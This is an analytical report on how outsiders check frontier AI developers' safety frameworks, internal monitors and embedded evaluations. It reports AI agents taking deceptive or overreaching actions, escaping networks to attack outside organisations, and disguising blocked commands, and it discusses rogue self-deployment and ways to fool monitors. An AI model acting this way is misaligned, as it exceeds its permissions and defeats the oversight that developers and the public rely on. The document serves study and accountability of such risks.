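Most of what outsiders know about the pauses and the internal monitors comes from the companies themselves, but outsiders can check some things. Anyone can grade what a company has put in writing. In early 2026, four developers also let METR test their best internal models and ask confidential questions about how the companies monitored those models.

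### Scoring the frameworks as documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. They did the work for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

They broke this standard into 65 criteria, such as whether a company states in advance how much risk it will accept and whether outsiders verify its safeguards. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a statement that it "may" do something. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company can dispute specific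 judgements.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Comparing the companies with each other is more revealing. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could improve a lot by copying promises its competitors have already made. Some of those promises may have been easy to make, though, because a company with weaker models is less likely to have to act on them.

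The scores most relevant to internal agents are for what Stelling and colleagues call assurance processes, which are meant to protect against misaligned models. The median was 6%, the lowest for any part of risk treatment. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, mainly because its framework includes an illustrative list of safety claims. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The scores may be low because nobody yet knows which measures will work, but they also mean that an outsider reading the frameworks can't tell how prepared a company is.

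The ranking matters less than the scores because it depends heavily on how the areas are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. On the other three areas alone, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, the AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, and readers can check the scores for themselves.

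The age of SaferAI's scores is a bigger problem. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced the texts it scored. OpenAI's framework is still in force, but its text hasn't changed, so it would get the same score before and after the company expanded its monitoring in 2026.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, and overrate one that makes good promises and breaks them. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. They also didn't judge whether the processes in a framework were any good, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

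Comparing versions of a framework is a more reliable check, because it needs no inside knowledge. Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 of its framework that it "will" update a safety case through testing and revised threat models, but in version 3.0 it said that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Neither company clearly explained its change, so outsiders can see that the wording got weaker but not whether the company had a good reason. xAI might, for example, have kept the outside tests and stopped promising them.

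### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than safety frameworks. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades, though not every expert graded every domain.

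Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI got 0.65, a failing grade, and didn't answer the survey, although it had for earlier editions.

The table compares the results from both projects that are most relevant to internal deployment.

| | Whole framework, Stelling and colleagues | Risk treatment, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework, Future of Life Institute | Existential safety, Future of Life Institute |
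|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | C- | F |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D | F |

Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. It includes an indicator for the monitoring and control of internal models. To meet the institute's fairly demanding standard for this indicator, a company needs concrete plans tied to specific capability thresholds, published methods for testing its controls, and procedures for investigating suspected scheming. General statements about monitoring aren't enough, and research counts only if the company says whether it is using the results.

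However, the experts gave one grade for the whole domain, which also covers a company's long-term strategy, safety research and support for outside researchers. A company with a D+ could have good monitoring and a poor strategy, or the reverse. Readers who want to know about monitors will learn more from the evidence behind the grade.

The panel questioned some of the companies' main safety methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention." OpenAI's network escape of 20 September illustrates the point, but the objection is weaker for sabotage that takes many steps.

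#### When outside testers see a model

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to its internal use of a model, and it said it completed those tests only after a period of broad internal use. Outside testers could therefore still influence whether OpenAI released the model to customers, but they were too late to influence whether its staff got it.

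The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before it begins. Earlier tests would still miss some problems, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, but OpenAI would at least have an outside opinion before it gave the model access to the company's code.

Other survey answers show how hard it is to learn about safeguards by asking companies. For its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked them which safeguards they required for broad internal deployment. The options included keeping logs of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity. Anthropic replied that its "nuanced rigorous approach" depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. It gave much the same answer in 2026.

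OpenAI answered the 2025 question by referring to its rule for models at the Critical level, and said it had no such models. It didn't mention its misalignment rule for models rated High in cybersecurity, which was at issue a few months later in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies may have answered honestly, but a reader couldn't tell from their answers whether either kept logs.

#### What the panel could not have known

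The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little.

The evidence sheet for OpenAI recorded that the company's monitor covered all standard internal coding deployments. The experts could not tell from this that OpenAI ran some cybersecurity tests without monitors for misaligned behaviour. Agents in those tests attacked Hugging Face about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

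The index also measures some things besides safety practice. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could oppose that ban and still monitor its agents well. This indicator is in the information-sharing domain, so it didn't affect the grades in the table.

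Both projects found that protection against misaligned models was among the weakest parts of company practice. Their results aren't completely independent. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Together, the results are good evidence that companies haven't shown outsiders adequate protection, but weaker evidence that companies lack it. Outsiders would need more access to find out.

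### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR got more access for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models at the time and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and published its overall findings in May.

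METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the process to be repeated at regular intervals. This approach suits internal deployment better than a review before each release. A pre-release review would come late for a model that staff were already using, and would never happen for one that the company kept internal.

METR mainly asked whether the companies' own agents could have started a rogue deployment, and how hard it would have been to stop one. It based its answer on six key facts, grouped under means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

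Suppose an AI agent has to speed up a program and runs out of the computing power it was given. It might start extra copies of itself under the name of an approved job and leave them running without telling anyone. This rogue deployment would require all three of the following: the skill to launch the copies, a reason to ignore the limit, and a monitor that missed what the agent was doing.

#### What the agents could do

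METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on each part of the test. METR assessed means using four of its own benchmarks and two others. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They were strongest on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as finding security flaws or making a program run faster. On these tasks, they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

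The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions, so they were better equipped to start a rogue deployment than to keep one hidden. Launching copies is mostly an engineering problem, but hiding them requires predicting where people will look.

#### Whether they would try

To assess motive, METR relied more on incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests than on benchmarks of models' tendencies or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which it gave little weight. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection.

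METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or to appear to have finished them. Some of these actions were egregious, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had acted egregiously to gain long-term power.

Real incidents are a sensible choice of evidence because models often recognise artificial tests. But METR could only count incidents somebody had noticed, so the lack of power-seeking incidents is weaker evidence against rare, careful attempts than against frequent, clumsy ones.

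The motive METR found is fairly limited. An agent trying to finish a task may have reason to take computing power it wasn't given, but it probably has little reason to keep copies of itself running for months afterwards.

#### Whether safeguards would stop them

METR thought that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. An agent working out a complicated plan would therefore probably have to write much of it where a monitor could read it. METR learned from the companies that their best models' design made long step-by-step reasoning impossible without a chain of thought. It also tested how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be.

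The monitors in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March played the part of an AI model and used "modest effort". But a model has to write out its planning, and the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time.

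This conclusion depends on models continuing to reason readably and reasonably honestly. The companies told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but companies can apply training pressure to it by accident, as OpenAI did with several models. The argument was probably sound in March, but it is weaker for newer models that have more control over what their reasoning reveals.

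#### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but "did not have the means to make them highly robust." The agents couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

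"Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the conclusion is about what agents could have done, not anything METR says they did. It still indicates that an agent in early 2026 could have caused trouble mainly in places where nobody was looking. That is more informative than a letter grade because it identifies the kind of failure a company should prepare for.

METR concluded that rogue agents couldn't withstand a determined response, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with that conclusion, because OpenAI shut down the remaining runs within two days of starting its main investigation. It is an imperfect example of a rogue deployment, though, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself for a test.

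But OpenAI had received warnings in May and June and had not fully acted on them. METR's reassuring conclusion applies once a company is investigating, and doesn't cover how long the company will take to start.

### How independent METR was

The companies couldn't veto METR's public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a nearly final draft as notice a week before publication, then made minor corrections and added some information after they commented.

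This freedom came from agreements for one pilot, and the companies' published frameworks don't guarantee it. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all twelve scored 0%.

A company could also protect itself by leaving the pilot, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would say nothing about it. If a fifth company had joined, shown METR a badly broken monitor and then left, readers would see the same list of four participants. Readers therefore can't infer anything about xAI's safeguards from its absence from the list, because METR may not have invited xAI, or xAI may have refused or withdrawn.

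The option to leave silently also gave companies some bargaining power, because METR could lose months of work if one of them was unhappy. METR says its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and some later judgements, such as which redactions to challenge. A reader commented below its summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true of a voluntary pilot, though companies also benefit when a reputable outsider vouches for them.

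Companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR noted a redaction in its report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says nothing else the companies removed was important to those conclusions. But it also says that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and readers can't judge how much those details mattered.

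METR also held back some unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend was reasonable. Relevance is harder to judge, because a minor embarrassment for a company might matter a lot to a regulator investigating it.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. This may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the report much less useful for putting pressure on any one of them. A reader who learns only that monitors varied in quality can't tell which company needs to improve. The Future of Life Institute does compare companies by name, but without seeing how their monitors work.

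These limits affect some of METR's findings more than others. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start rogue deployments. The companies had little to gain from that conclusion, so METR's wish to stay on good terms with them is unlikely to have produced it. The more reassuring findings deserve somewhat more caution because they depend partly on what the companies told METR about their models and monitors. METR stands by all its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

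### Whether METR has repeated the exercise

METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. There is no clear public sign that it has begun, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because METR published the pilot about two months after the assessment period ended.

METR published another report on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, but it isn't the repeat. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report covers only Anthropic and examines how much AI is accelerating the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. If other companies are moving at a similar pace, an assessment of agents from February and March will soon be out of date.

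Redactions were also a more serious problem in the November report. METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

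## Evaluators working inside the company

METR's pilot relied partly on what four companies told it about their own monitors. Evaluators could check more of this themselves in an embedded assessment, where they work at the company's offices and have access to its systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues say they should have "employee-like access", roughly what a company gives its own staff for similar risk assessments or gives its senior alignment researchers. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

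METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, and by mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host more. The agreements OpenAI has signed since then give evaluators much less access than its chief executive promised.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Most outside testers have given a model questions or tasks over the internet before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but they reveal little about what happens once staff connect the model to the company's code.

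An evaluator inside the company can find out which agents' activity reaches the monitor and try to get past the monitor. METR described one flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The evaluator can also compare an agent's actual permissions with its intended ones.

Incident records and staff are just as useful. The records include alerts that someone looked at and dismissed, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which the public learned about only when the company chose to describe it. Staff can explain why a log has a gap or admit that nobody reads a certain kind of flag. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, then requested a more complete set of transcripts.

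A company could instead build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators to test. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and that the company would have to keep updating it. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because remote access usually means sending credentials over the internet, where an attacker might steal them.

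Evaluators inside the company still face some of the problems of testing AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. An embedded evaluator can at least test the monitor the company actually uses. But real systems often involve many agents at once, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that this makes results much more variable.

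### Three engagements in 2026

Evaluators have completed three embedded engagements whose terms are at least partly public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Incident investigation at OpenAI | Monitoring review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March 2026 | July and August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research | One from METR and one from Redwood Research |
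| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Access | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Records of agents' behaviour, but no way to query the model or reach infrastructure data directly | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
| What the public got | A report with sensitive details removed | A report on the agents' behaviour | A broad summary of a 61-page private report |

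In an exercise at Anthropic, METR found that internal agents' traffic could end up in the wrong category, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR drew on this exercise in its Frontier Risk Report. It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic has verified the repairs.

METR and Redwood's review of monitoring at OpenAI produced the outside estimate of coverage discussed earlier. CNA reports that the two evaluators also found ways for agents to keep many of their actions from being monitored and to get around permission restrictions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR later corrected that claim because OpenAI was still working on one. Neither METR nor Redwood has verified the repairs.

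The incident investigation didn't cover OpenAI's repairs, and it was short of time. OpenAI at first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all of the agents' 70,000 messages and files in six days, each researcher would have had to read about eight a minute, eight hours a day. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

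Mother Jones rightly concludes that it was "not exactly a complete study". But the researchers were open about these problems, and they still found a good deal that differed from OpenAI's account, such as why the agents sought access to Hugging Face.

In the monitoring review, by contrast, the evaluators had deeper access but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently say what it had removed. As a result, the public knows more about the investigation with limited access than about this review. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a company clearly has more reason to restrict what evaluators publish when they have seen more.

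### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He argued that they were key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. Charnock and colleagues understand this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement, which would be a big change from engagements lasting a few weeks.

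Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics judged OpenAI's later agreements by that phrase.

At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor to read documents in a meeting room.

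### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, described earlier, is also relevant to embedded assessment. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,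 which he denies.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to the statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said that an investigation had confirmed this, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

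OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but its account is hard to check without those details. The researchers describe conversations that OpenAI has not documented publicly, and they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

In both accounts, though, contact with an outside safety organisation was part of the problem. An engineer who remembers this will be careful about what to tell an evaluator working inside the company. Written rules on what staff may share would help whichever account is right, because employees could follow them and OpenAI could cite a specific rule if someone broke it.

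The three also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and METR was among the evaluators it announced six weeks later.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the work, these organisations get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including versions of models saved during training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

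Apollo Research has the largest announced team. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control measures that apply to it or its successors. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

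METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

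Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developer wanted. The six-week review begins in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will be able to read raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

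Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly a way for the public to check on OpenAI.

None of these remits focuses on containment, although the Hugging Face attack was a containment failure. An outside team could repeat OpenAI's September attack exercise on the rebuilt environment. Until one does, outsiders will know more about whether OpenAI's models would try to escape than about whether they could succeed.

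#### Talking to employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if the company formally confirms it, which it calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

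Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for one team's agents for most of October. If Apollo has the logs for that team and month, it can look for the gap and report it. If the logs are outside its agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI confirms the gap, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that it declined to confirm something but may not learn what.

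OpenAI's rule lets the company being assessed decide whether the report includes a claim that Apollo can't otherwise prove. The rule has a reasonable justification, since employees misremember things and sometimes repeat rumours, and a public report shouldn't present a casual remark as a finding. But evaluators could deal with that themselves by asking for a second source, as journalists do.

The rule about unlisted employees is harder to defend. People often tell an outsider things they have not told their managers, and Charnock and colleagues mention that this can happen when evaluators work on site. An employee who knows that the evaluators must first involve OpenAI will probably keep quiet, particularly after the October dismissals.

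### Whether this is employee-like access

Several AI safety researchers said it was not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four had access to the company's internal Slack, where much of the daily discussion happens. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

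OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

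Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which largely settles the question for its own case. OpenAI's reply is a good reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't make them what Altman promised. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He is glad the assessments are happening, with credible partners and without anyone forcing OpenAI to arrange them, but says they don't meet the pledge.

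"Employee-like" is an imprecise standard, because most employees can't see everything either. Charnock and colleagues more usefully list seven questions that evaluators and developers should settle before an assessment. The table compares their recommendations with Transluce's terms, which are among the most fully published of the four.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
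|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least monitoring, agents' permissions and security, and alignment | Selected tests of alignment |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A handful of models and selected records. OpenAI decides on further requests |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When does it happen? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Once, with a follow-up intended for early 2027 |
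| What are the terms? | Agreed rights of access, independence and legal protection | OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing. Transluce takes no fee |
| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Who hears serious concerns? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body | OpenAI executives, then a board committee, which also gets the full report |

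Transluce's terms come closest to the recommendations on the last question. Complaints can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also contact directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least some people with authority over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce will also say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

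The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious weakness for anyone interested in internal deployment. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model, but can't publish any results about it. If it found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its testers, the committee would know, but OpenAI could keep using the model internally for months without the public learning of the problem from Transluce.

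Some other restrictions are less worrying than they sound. One is that OpenAI gets to approve members of the research teams in many cases, which Mother Jones objects to. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Countries also have a say over which inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets, and the agency's inspections are still useful. OpenAI's control over conversations and further access matters more than its control over who joins the teams.

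### What Anthropic and the others have arranged

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, with access comparable to an employee's. The access Anthropic describes is broader than that described in any of OpenAI's four agreements, but Accenture hasn't published findings that would show how much access it received.

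In early October, Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits, and METR was investigating the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations. Anthropic has since allowed detailed outside scrutiny of at least one sensitive subject, how much AI is speeding up its research, which METR covered in its November report (described earlier). The report didn't examine how well Anthropic monitors its agents.

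Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment. Google, Meta and xAI have made the accord's promise about outside evaluators, but none appears to have announced an embedded assessment of its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues note that one of Meta's models also reached the internet from a misconfigured test and compromised another company's systems, so Meta has as much reason as the others to host an assessment. On the five-level scale, these companies have stated an intention.

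### Funding and conflicts of interest

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already did business together before the assessment. They run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. A damaging report on Anthropic could hurt a partnership that Accenture also profits from, so even honest staff might give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on a close question. But Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so it may depend less on one developer's goodwill than a small nonprofit does.

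Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. This arrangement leaves much less room for conflicts of interest, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's consent for the larger assessment it hopes to do next year. METR acknowledged a similar dependence in its pilot with four companies.

According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that its owners could one day gain a great deal from staying on good terms with OpenAI, the company it is assessing.

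Requiring every developer to pay into a common fund, and having someone else choose the evaluators, would remove much of this problem, but no such fund exists. For now, the money has to come either directly from the developer or from donors, who have their own opinions about AI. Publishing the payments and other business ties, as Transluce has done with its terms, at least lets readers take them into account.

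### Trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to a rival. The concern is reasonable, because somebody who spends four months inside OpenAI might learn how it trains its models just by overhearing colleagues, even if the assessment has nothing to do with training.

Companies can manage much of this physically. In the monitoring review at OpenAI, the evaluators had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. European Central Bank inspectors work in rooms they can lock and get read-only access to a bank's relevant systems. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect source code on the other side's secured computers and can't take copies.

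Cooling-off periods address the risk from what evaluators remember. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI evaluator might need one such rule barring work for the developer's competitors, to protect the developer's secrets, and another barring work for the developer itself, so that nobody writes a lenient report in the hope of a job. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, evaluators could be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

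A less respectable worry among developers is that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. A court once ordered Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could also be ordered to hand over an evaluator's notes. This is a realistic risk for OpenAI, which California sued in November over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that couldn't find anything damaging would provide no assurance. They propose setting procedures for handling legal demands and letting the company check a draft for factual errors and publish a response.

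The main difficulty is preventing a company from using trade secrets as an excuse to remove unfavourable findings. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but an embarrassing number can also be confidential, so it may be impossible to tell which reason led to its removal. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore important.

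### What a developer must say before anyone can find it false

Access is most useful when evaluators have a clear claim to check. OpenAI has similarly argued that the most useful test reports specify what claim the test was meant to examine. Many public statements about internal monitoring are too vague to check. A company that claims to have "robust monitoring" can still say its monitoring is robust overall after an evaluator finds a dozen weaknesses.

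One of the claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI, "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use," is better because a single real attempt would make it false. But the company and the evaluator could disagree about what counts as an attempt. For example, when the early Mythos model disguised a blocked command and tried again, it may have been subverting a control measure or only trying to finish its task. The claim has to specify whether such cases count before anyone looks at the evidence.

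It also needs a model, a period and an account of how the company looked. Suppose a developer made this statement:

*From October to December, Model X ran one million sessions inside the company. Our monitor examined 94% of them. It catches 90% of planted attempts to disable monitoring or corrupt training data, whatever the model's purpose. People reviewed every serious flag and found no real attempt.*

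The figures are invented, but a developer with a working monitor should be able to produce real ones. Each part of the statement could turn out to be false.

| Part of the statement | Evidence that could refute it | Access an evaluator needs | What a redaction could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million sessions | A higher count in records that the monitoring team doesn't produce | Logs of computing use | Agents that the company left out of its total |
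| 94% examined | Gaps between those records and the monitor's own | The monitor's logs and code | The kinds of work that went unmonitored |
| 90% of planted attempts caught | A lower score on new attempts that the developer hasn't seen | Permission to test the live monitor | How easy the company's own tests were |
| People reviewed every serious flag | Flags with no decision attached | Incident records and the reviewers themselves | Alerts that staff closed without reading |
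| No real attempt | A closed case that meets the definition | Transcripts, including chains of thought | Cases on which the company and evaluator disagreed |

The evaluator should do some of this without relying on the monitor, for example by reading a random sample of sessions that it didn't flag. One clear attempt in the sample would refute the claim, but finding none would prove much less. After reading 3,000 random sessions without finding an attempt, an evaluator could be about 95% confident only that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains one. That still allows for hundreds of attempts in a million sessions.

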